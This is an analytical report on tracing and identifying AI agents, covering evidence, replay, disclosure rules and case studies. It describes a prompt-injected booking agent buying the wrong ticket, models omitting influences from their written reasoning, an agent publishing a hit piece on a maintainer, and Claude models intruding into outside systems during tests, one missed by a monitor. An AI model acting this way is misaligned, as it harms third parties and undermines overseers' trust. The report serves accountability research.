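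Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a timestamp from a qualified provider shows the correct time and that the data has not changed since. An ordinary transparency log would not automatically receive this presumption. The presumption covers only the time and integrity of the record, so an agency could still timestamp a false account of what its agent did.

An automated verdict on which agent caused a failure is harder to use as evidence than the log itself. American federal courts admit expert evidence only if it rests on reliable methods, and they can consider a method's known error rate. The best method in the comparison by Guo and colleagues identified the correct step in 31% of natural failures in hand-built agent teams, so it would be a weak basis for expert testimony. It could still help an expert decide which part of a long log to read first.

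### How long the evidence lasts

The traveller may not notice the wrong ticket until check-in, weeks after the agent stopped running. By then, the agency may have deleted the prompts, and the provider may have retired the model. Some laws set minimum retention periods, and American companies must also preserve relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company then loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, a federal court can order measures to make up for the harm. The court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes its logs after a week, before anyone complains, may therefore face no penalty under this rule.

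Nobody can recover a deleted conversation from its hash in a transparency log. An agency could keep full records of purchases for longer than records of searches, since a purchase is more likely to lead to a dispute.

### Outputs that nobody can reproduce

An expert might rerun the booking to see whether the agent makes the same mistake. Language models choose tokens partly at random, and web pages and fares change, so the second run may differ even if nothing is wrong with the records.

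Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that an investigator cannot tell from a transcript whether an event caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They say the investigator should restore the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. For the flight, this could mean restoring the agency's agent to just before it read a web page, then running it with and without the hidden text.

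The saved point has to be accurate, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this is easy to get wrong. They restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of the model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An expert who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The snapshots had identical hashes but did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

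The final result was the same in every run, so checking the outcome alone would also have missed it. Exact replay may be impossible for a model on a provider's servers because the customer cannot control everything that affects the output.

The expert can instead rerun each version many times and compare how often the mistake occurs. Suppose the agent buys business class in 62 of 100 runs with the hidden text and in 3 of 100 without it. If the runs faithfully recreate the original conditions, the probability that the hidden text was necessary for the wrong purchase is at least

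(0.62 − 0.03) / 0.62 ≈ 95%.

If the agent also bought business class in 40 of the runs without the text, the same calculation would give a minimum probability of only about 35%. The text might still have caused the purchase, but these runs alone would not show that it more likely than not did so.

A change that prevents the failure does not necessarily show where it began. For example, asking the traveller for confirmation might have prevented the wrong purchase, but the model would still have misread the fare. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it makes the failed run succeed, explicitly draws this distinction.

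### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kühlewind and Birkholz would include this reasoning in the records where the model's provider makes it available. A log might contain the sentence "The traveller likes legroom, so I will choose J." Such text may leave out what influenced the choice, even though it looks like direct evidence of a motive.

Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by placing hints to the answers in models' prompts. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. The rates may differ for current models, but the experiment shows why a court should not treat the absence of a factor from an agent's reasoning as proof that it had no influence. An agent steered by hidden text could give legroom as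 its reason and never mention the text.

Models also treat the same claim differently depending on where it appears. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A log that records the words but not their source therefore omits information that can affect the agent's behaviour.

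Written reasoning is still a useful lead. If it mentions a particular web page, an investigator can check whether the agent opened that page and rerun the agent without the page. The record of what the agent received and did should carry more weight than the agent's explanation.

### False accusations

An identifier in a log can make an accusation look more certain than it is. If the airline's record lists TA5:1006, it shows that the order came with that instance's credential. But someone may have stolen the credential, several instances may have shared it, or the instance may have correctly followed another agent's mistaken instruction. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an identifier as conclusive, and their advice applies equally to a complete set of signed records.

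Automated analysis can add to the danger by attributing a fault to a named agent. When the method of Guo and colleagues flagged a decision in Who&When for misusing information, that decision was the decisive error only 11.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% for inserted errors in Magentic-One. The method therefore lets the final judgment overrule individual findings. A lawyer who quoted one finding without that context could easily mislead a court.

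In the British Post Office scandal, courts trusted computer records too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change branch accounts remotely without the operators' knowledge. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, but the defendants had little access to the records that could have provided that evidence.

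The small firm that runs a booking agent could be in a similar position if a large airline accused it of placing a fraudulent order. It would need the airline's original records, the history of who could use the credential, and details of any known faults in the logging software. It would also need the time and money to have an expert examine this evidence, which may be unrealistic in a dispute over a €390 ticket.

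## How deployed agents identify themselves and how incidents have been traced

Signatures, delegation tokens and audit records help an investigator only if companies use them. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Platforms for building business agents generally leave this disclosure to their business customers.

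Websites get little more information. The developers of seven of the 30 agents publish a stable user-agent string (the label a browser or other program sends to describe itself) and a list of IP addresses, so a website can check that a visitor with that label comes from one of those addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

These figures describe what companies had documented by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test what the agents sent to websites, and only four of the 30 developers replied with substantive comments. Some agents may therefore disclose more or less than their documentation suggests.

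### What a signed request identifies

ChatGPT Agent uses Web Bot Auth, a method of signing web requests that works in three steps:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software signs part of each request with the matching private key.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature.

The method is still being standardised. The IETF working group's first draft of the protocol dates from September 2026, according to the references in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for websites to set terms and charge for agents' visits.

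A signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case from Cequence, which sells bot protection. In one week of October 2026, attackers trying stolen passwords in bulk made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a popular consumer agent. That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week. If the marketplace had relied on the name, it would have blamed the wrong company.

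The signature identifies the company that operates the agent, but not the user or whether the user approved the action. If the booking agency's agent signed its order, the airline would know which company to contact about the business-class ticket, but not which instance placed the order or what model and scaffold it used. The signature may not cover the details of the order either, because the software signs only part of the request. The airline would still need a delegation token or a payment mandate to show that the traveller gave permission, and the agency's logs for the rest.

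Web Bot Auth is easiest to use when the company hosts the agent. For an agent on a user's own computer, the company would have to put a signing key on that machine, where someone could copy it, or sign each request remotely.

### Arkose Labs' estimate of uptake

Arkose Labs sells software that detects bots and fraud. In its data for July to September 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified disclosure of identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). The other 2.3% had a verified Web Bot Auth signature (Hinton, 2026, *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*).

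The data come from steps that Arkose protects for its customers, such as logins, registrations, checkouts and password resets. Arkose recognises agents by a session's behaviour and environment, including the browser and the timing of the model's reasoning. It counts only named products as agents and all other automation as bots, so it would count a home-made attack tool as a bot.

Outsiders cannot check these classifications. Arkose published percentages and multiples but no session counts, though it disclosed that named agents made up only about one in 5,200 protected sessions. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because in June Arkose Labs' *Arkose Agent Trust Manager Helps Companies Accelerate Revenue* announced a product for classifying agents, including those that do not identify themselves. The announcement gave ChatGPT's agent mode as an example of an agent that does not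 identify itself. But Staufer and colleagues had already documented its signatures, and in Arkose's own later data it signed 78.4% of its sessions.

An agent that gave its correct name in an unsigned user-agent string would still count as having no verified disclosure, so the 97.7% figure does not mean that nearly all agents hide their identity.

The figure also depends heavily on which products are popular. If ChatGPT's agent signed 78.4% of its legitimate sessions, it accounted for at most about 2.9% of all legitimate agent sessions (2.3 / 78.4). Most of the others came from products that rarely or never sign. One is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September and that looks like a Chrome browser to websites. Its sessions grew more than 30-fold that month. If Meta started signing Muse's requests, the overall figure could rise quickly.

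Arkose measured the steps where mistaken identity can cause harm, but most agent visits are less risky. In a separate Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits in October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. In about one in seven, the agent went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account.

Even if Muse signed its requests, another source of evidence, the user's instructions, may become unavailable. According to Hinton, Meta plans to add end-to-end encryption that would prevent Meta itself from seeing those instructions. If a user then denied having asked for a purchase, a court could not obtain the instruction from Meta.

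### Recognising agents that do not disclose themselves

Independent researchers have tested whether websites can recognise agents without the agents' cooperation. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in forums on a test website. Each agent made 1,000 attempts, and 56 students did the same tasks for comparison. Browser details often failed to distinguish agents that used the same browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them well. For example, some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while a commercial bot detector from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare detected one.

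*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined such behaviour with network data and identified six agents with 100% accuracy on its own test site. Three of the six, AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier was telling them apart by differences between their scaffolds. A website's logs might therefore help to identify the scaffold even if they contain no clue to the model.

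Neither method identifies the user or the instance, so copies of one booking agent working for thousands of different travellers might look alike. Both studies also used controlled websites. A developer could change an agent's behaviour in an update, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may act more like people.

On a real website, the first clue may be a pattern across many visits. Cequence noticed that automated traffic at a large telecom company identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of the browser came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but this traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours. That suggested a single operator was updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud, but it did not show which customer had authorised each visit.

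A single session can also mix human and agent activity. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* gives the example of a shopper who browses a store and then hands the checkout to an agent. Detecting an agent somewhere in that session would not establish whether the shopper or the agent clicked "buy".

### Three cases

Case reports can show which evidence linked an incident to a product, a model or a person, but not how often tracing succeeds, because harm that nobody notices or connects to an agent rarely becomes a case. The facts in them may also be disputed. Yao, who analyses one of the cases below as a possible tort, warns that such reports are not final findings on what happened.

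| Case | What was identified | By whom, and how quickly | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon v. Perplexity | The product, its developer and the customers' accounts | Amazon, which knew of the product before its release | Whether a given request came from the customer or the agent, unless Amazon could infer it |
| Attack on a matplotlib maintainer | The scaffold, then an anonymous operator | Observers within days; the operator came forward after six days | The operator's name, the model that wrote the post and how much the operator directed it |
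| Claude models' intrusions during tests | The models, the individual runs and the company running them | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest incident in its first report and seven months after one it found later | How to divide fault between Anthropic and its testing partner |

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

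In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's site. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if the customers had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims against Perplexity.

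Amazon knew which company made the Assistant, and the customers were logged in to their own accounts. The dispute was over who the access should be attributed to, which did not depend on which model or instance was running.

The court left open whether a company could be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if the company's own servers communicated with the website. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI could find it harder to argue that only the user accessed a site. A signature on the agent's requests would help a website prove OpenAI's involvement, which may give companies a reason not to sign.

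The ruling was also preliminary and covered only the two anti-hacking laws. Amazon could still pursue other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent behind the account, "MJ Rathbun", then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

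The scaffold was fairly easy to identify. On 12 February, Willison (2026) wrote that the agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, pointing to the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which are associated with that scaffold.

Shambaugh then used public GitHub data to reconstruct the account's activity, as The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* describes. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent instructions at any time.

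Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership, the operator would send Shambaugh a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a simple credential that proves control of the account without revealing a name.

The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026), the operator had run OpenClaw on a virtual machine with its own accounts. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it before publication.

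Shambaugh had no logs to check this against except the agent's GitHub activity. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, but he set out the evidence for each possibility.

It is also unclear who wrote some of the agent's instructions. OpenClaw keeps them in a file that the agent can edit, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added or changed. Dated snapshots of the file could have shown when the line appeared, and a log of edits might have shown who added it.

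The AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* entry lists the operator and the model as unidentified. A court order to GitHub might have produced an email address or payment details. The model companies might also have had records, but an investigator would first have needed to work out which companies to ask, and each would have had only part of the history.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

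In the third case, the company that had run the agents found the victims. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. By 24 July, it had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in three incidents among 141,006 runs. It sent notices to all three on 27 July.

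The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could identify the model and the individual runs behind each incident because it had kept the transcripts.

In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its first, AI-assisted search had missed. One of these, from January, recorded a fourth intrusion, this one by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all, the four incidents involved seven runs.

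Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

An AI reviewer can also make mistakes. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' written reasoning, missed one of the known incidents because it concluded from the reasoning that the target was simulated. The wider search is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic had not missed many similar incidents, but it does not prove that Anthropic found them all.

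Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it largely accepted the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. The transcripts were more reliable as a record of the models' actions than of the reasons for them.

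Anthropic's reports also do not establish who was legally at fault. Anthropic attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the test environments, and chose to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

If one of the victims had noticed the intrusion first, tracing it would have been much harder. The victim's logs might have contained an IP address, but identifying the model and the run would probably have required Anthropic's or Irregular's records.

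## Rules that require identification, and results of earlier identifier schemes

Anthropic could trace Claude's intrusions to individual runs because it had kept the transcripts. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep comparable records from December 2027, but only for certain uses of AI. Financial, aviation and telephone regulators have more experience with compulsory identifiers, and their results suggest how a scheme for agents might work.

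### The EU AI Act as amended in July 2026

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows new deadlines of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses.

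One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*.

A high-risk system must be able to automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. Deployers have a similar duty. Six months may be too short if, for example, a job applicant discovers after eight months that an agent misread their CV. Regulators can request the provider's logs, but victims don't have this power and would need a court order, for example under the Product Liability Directive.

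The Act sets a general logging rule but specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must include the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The start and end times are the closest thing to a record of an instance that the Act requires.

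Before releasing a system with a listed high-risk use, providers must also register themselves and the system in an EU database. Public authorities must register their use of such systems too, but the public cannot see entries on policing and migration. The amendment did not postpone the registration article, which formally applied from 2 August 2026. But the article depends on a classification that does not apply until December 2027, so providers probably have little to register before then.

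Neither duty would apply to the traveller's booking agent, because buying plane tickets is not a listed high-risk use. A company that set the same general-purpose agent to rank job applicants would generally become the provider of a high-risk system. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Popular scaffolds can have more than two releases a day, so providers and regulators may disagree about when small changes add up to a significant one.

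The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI already applies. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is obvious. Most of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues had no documented disclosure of this kind at the end of 2025, so the rule could change the behaviour of many products. However, Chan and colleagues point out that a person who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. The duty also protects only people, and when the traveller's agent sends an order to the airline's agent, there is no person to inform.

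A related rule requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a way that software can detect. For systems released before August 2026, providers had until 2 December to comply. The mark shows that an AI produced the content but does not have to identify the system.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the developer must also track and report serious incidents. Openly released models that don't pose this risk are exempt from the documentation duties, although these are the models people can most easily run at home.

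| Duty | Applies from | What it identifies | Effect on the flight booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's events; each use only for remote biometric identification | None |
| Register the system | In practice, probably December 2027 | The provider and the system | None |
| Tell people they face an AI | August 2026 | Neither the model, the scaffold nor the instance | Only when the agent deals with a person |
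| Mark generated content | August 2026; December 2026 for older systems | Neither the model, the scaffold nor the instance | Possibly, for text the agent writes |
| Document the model | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | The model | The model's developer keeps a file, which the traveller cannot demand |

No duty in the table requires a record of the system prompt, tools and memory that an agent had when it acted. A careful provider could include them in its logs, but the Act does not require this.

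### NIST's work and laws outside the EU

American federal agencies have approached agent identity mainly through voluntary guidance. In a concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project to build and document working examples from commercially available products. The project would link agents to particular users and log their actions. Its first phase covers agents inside companies, where the company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. That phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases could include public-facing or individual agents. This order makes sense for an engineering project, but it postpones the case in which a victim most needs help, when the agent comes from outside and belongs to a stranger.

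The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on those comments, reports that people often share their own logins with agents, as members of the OpenID Foundation had also reported, or run agents under their own accounts on a local computer. According to the post, consumer agents are harder to manage than company ones because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at ways to tie an agent's credential to its user. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out principles for designing such systems.

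The government has a similar problem with its own agents. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommended that companies training or testing highly capable agents collect and retain evidence of incidents, tell affected parties and notify the government, but these practices are also voluntary. The document defines an agent as at least one generative model with scaffolding software, and allows for sub-agents, so its terms would suit an attribution rule.

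US state laws mostly require disclosure that a machine is involved. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose generative AI in certain situations, such as when a customer clearly asks. Neither law requires the agent to have an identifier.

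South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI. Some large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country whom the authorities can contact. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published the same month, addresses agent identity more directly but is voluntary.

China has gone further with registration. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation and similar algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details of them with the government and display a filing number. Since September 2025, AI services must also put the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content into the metadata of files they generate. That reference number could identify a single output, which is more specific than anything the AI Act requires. But the metadata rule covers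 content such as images and text files, not actions such as placing an order.

None of these laws gives each running agent its own identifier. The closest binding rules come from industries that had to identify machines or calls before AI agents became common.

### Algorithm codes in European trading records

Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to report which person or algorithm was responsible for each trade in most listed securities. The report has one field for the investment decision and another for its execution. The firm gives each algorithm an identifier of up to 50 characters, which must be unique to one set of code or trading strategy. If a trader and an algorithm both helped to execute the order, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible.

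The regulator gets the report by the end of the next working day. Trading venues also keep their order records, including the algorithm codes, for at least five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs. The code identifies a program, not a running copy of it. But each order has its own number and timestamp, so an investigator can normally find the particular event.

The scheme's weakness is that the firm chooses the code and fills in the report. A regulator can compare the report with the firm's internal records, but the firm wrote those too. The firm could reuse an old code after rewriting the algorithm, and an outsider would struggle to notice.

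Errors in trade reports can last for years. In 2019, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for about 220 million reporting errors over nearly ten years. The errors predate the algorithm codes, so they do not measure how accurate the codes are. But if a large, closely supervised bank could send a regulator inaccurate data for that long, a small company that runs agents probably could too.

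A client's algorithm can also be missing from the report. When a hedge fund makes its own decisions by algorithm and sends the orders through a broker, the broker's report identifies the fund but has no code for the fund's algorithm. An airline would be in much the same position if it knew which company had sent an order but not which agent.

The same reporting system had clearer success in identifying companies. A firm may not carry out a reportable trade for a client that is eligible for a Legal Entity Identifier but does not have one. The number of identifiers worldwide roughly doubled during 2017 as the deadline approached, but so many clients still lacked one in January 2018 that the EU's markets regulator allowed a six-month transition. The rule worked because the identifier was cheap and clients wanted to keep trading.

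### India's tags for retail trading algorithms

Indian brokers let customers connect their own software through an API. In 2021, India's securities regulator, SEBI, observed that neither brokers nor stock exchanges could tell which of the resulting orders came from algorithms. Websites now have a similar problem with agents.

SEBI announced new rules in February 2025 and, after several delays, applied them to all brokers from April 2026. The exchange registers an algorithm and gives it an identifier, which the broker attaches to every order. The customer's software must connect from a fixed IP address that the broker has approved, using a key specific to that customer. An investigator can therefore trace an order to an algorithm, a broker and a customer.

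The rules also treat the broker as the principal and a company that supplies algorithms through the broker's API as its agent. A customer can therefore complain to the broker about a fault in the supplier's software without first proving which company was responsible.

If users cannot see an algorithm's logic, SEBI requires the supplier to hold a research analyst's licence and to register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. The re-registration rule would be hard to apply to an AI agent, because a new system prompt or a note that the agent saves to its own memory might count as a change in logic.

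A customer who writes an algorithm for personal use has to register it only if it sends more than ten orders a second. Below that rate, orders carry a generic tag that marks them as automated but does not identify the algorithm. Someone could stay under the limit to avoid registration, or bypass the API by having software click through the broker's ordinary website. AI agents that operate a browser make using the website easier. The scheme has covered all brokers for only eight months, so there has been little time for enforcement cases to show how common either tactic is.

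Requiring a fixed internet address also burdens honest customers, since many home connections do not have one. A hobbyist who places two automated orders a day may have to pay an internet provider for a fixed address or rent a server that has one.

### Remote ID for drones

In the United States, most drones that require registration must broadcast a Remote ID signal while flying. The signal includes an identifier for the drone, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of the operator's controls. Anyone nearby can receive it with a suitable phone, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and authorised agencies can look up the owner's name and address. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar division between public and restricted information for agents.

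Manufacturers do part of the enforcement, because they must build drones with built-in Remote ID to test the equipment before take-off and stay on the ground if it fails. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module or fly without one at approved sites. The FAA planned to enforce the rule on operators from September 2023, but waited another six months because modules were scarce and it had approved few sites.

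The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2024 that local police forces often knew little about Remote ID, the signal that identifies a drone, and that the FAA had no plan or timetable for helping them use it. The signal is of little use to police officers who cannot receive it or look up the drone's owner. Agent identifiers would have the same problem if police or small businesses had no simple way to read them.

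Evasion takes little skill. Someone can build a drone without a transmitter, or remove the module from an older one. The rule does not require a digital signature on the broadcast, and hobbyists have published software that uses cheap radio hardware to fake broadcasts from drones that do not exist. In 2023, German researchers reported flaws in several DJI drones that could let users change the serial number or disable DJI's earlier identification signal.

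The scheme also reduces operators' privacy, because anyone who receives the signal can find them. A drone racer's company challenged the rule as an unreasonable search. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022 but did not rule out later cases about how the authorities use the data.

### Caller authentication

The American telephone system's scheme is closer to a credential for agents, because it uses digital signatures and passes them between companies. Fraudsters had been able to display almost any number on a recipient's phone. STIR/SHAKEN, which large phone companies had to adopt on their internet-based networks by June 2021, works as follows:

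1. The caller's phone company considers what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. It signs a statement containing both numbers, the time and a grade. An A means that it knows the customer and has established their right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it merely passed on a call from elsewhere.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade when it decides whether to label or block the call.

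The signature identifies the phone company that vouches for the call. It does not name the caller, but the company can use its records to find the customer.

Signatures that authenticate phone calls are often lost on the way because older parts of the telephone network cannot carry them. TransNexus, which sells call authentication software, found that only about 40% of calls were still signed when they reached the recipient's provider in 2024. An agent's identifier could be lost in the same way as it passes between companies.

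The effect of the signatures on unwanted calls is hard to judge. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, including legitimate reminders and notices. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over roughly the same period. Call-blocking apps, lawsuits and people's declining willingness to report calls could all have affected these figures.

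A genuine signature can mislead. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The calls displayed the number of a former state party chair. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with an A-level attestation, even though the caller had no right to the number.

The telephone industry's tracing group followed the calls through successive companies' records to Lingo and its customer, Life Corporation. But the public learned of Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned the calls, when the man who made the recording spoke to NBC News. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

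The FCC's registration database is a stronger tool than the signature. Phone companies must register in it and describe how they prevent illegal calls, and other companies must refuse calls that come directly from an unlisted provider. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers from the database. Removal penalises a company that vouches carelessly, although its owners may be able to return under a new name.

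| Scheme | What it identifies | Who checks | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithm codes | A trading program, chosen and named by the firm | The regulator, mostly afterwards | Reuse a code; trade as a broker's client |
| India's trading tags | A registered program and the customer's connection | The broker and the exchange, before the order goes through | Stay under the rate limit; automate the website |
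| Drone Remote ID | One drone and the location of its operator | Police or anyone nearby with a receiver | Build a drone without it; broadcast false signals |
| STIR/SHAKEN | The phone company that vouches for a call | The recipient's phone company | Route through old equipment; find a careless company |

Remote ID depends on someone nearby noticing a missing or false signal. Brokers in India and the phone companies can stop an order or a call before it does harm, which gives customers a more immediate reason to comply. None of the four schemes checks whether the machine or caller behaved properly.

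### Who could enforce agent identifiers

Governments could require identifiers directly, but they would depend on other companies to notice missing ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require certain important services to collect identifiers, such as banks when an agent makes a large payment. They also consider identifiers worthwhile when agents contact people, because an agent that can persuade humans to act can do much more than it could alone. Registering agents as companies, as some have proposed, would add another authority that could issue or withdraw an identifier.

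Banks are probably in the best position to enforce such a rule. They already have to identify their customers, they can decline a payment, and they often lose money to fraud. A bank could accept an ordinary card payment for a €390 fare but require a verified agent and a recorded delegation for a €50,000 transfer. This requirement would mainly show whether the account holder or an agent made the transfer, and which agent it was. It would add little to what the bank knows about the account holder.

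Telephone companies could apply their existing rules to agents that make calls. A company might check the agent's identifier when signing the call and keep the identifier in the call record. This would help distinguish one malfunctioning instance from the thousands of others that a deployer runs from the same block of numbers.

Online platforms have a reason to identify agents that spam their users or try to log in with stolen passwords, but they may also want to use identification rules to exclude competitors. Amazon, for example, has its own AI shopping assistant. A government that let platforms refuse unidentified agents might therefore also need to require them to treat identified agents fairly.

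Cloud providers know who pays for a server and can switch it off. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that they verify the identity of their foreign customers. But a provider usually cannot see what an agent on a rented server is doing, especially when the traffic is encrypted, so verification would be more useful for finding a customer after a complaint than for recognising an unidentified agent in advance.

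A standard can become widely adopted without a law requiring it. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, the secure version of the web's main protocol, which became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that did not use it. Large companies could have a similar effect if their own agents refused to deal with unidentified ones. But HTTPS also protected the websites that adopted it, whereas an agent's identifier mainly benefits other people, so deployers have less reason to add one voluntarily.

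### Agents that people run themselves

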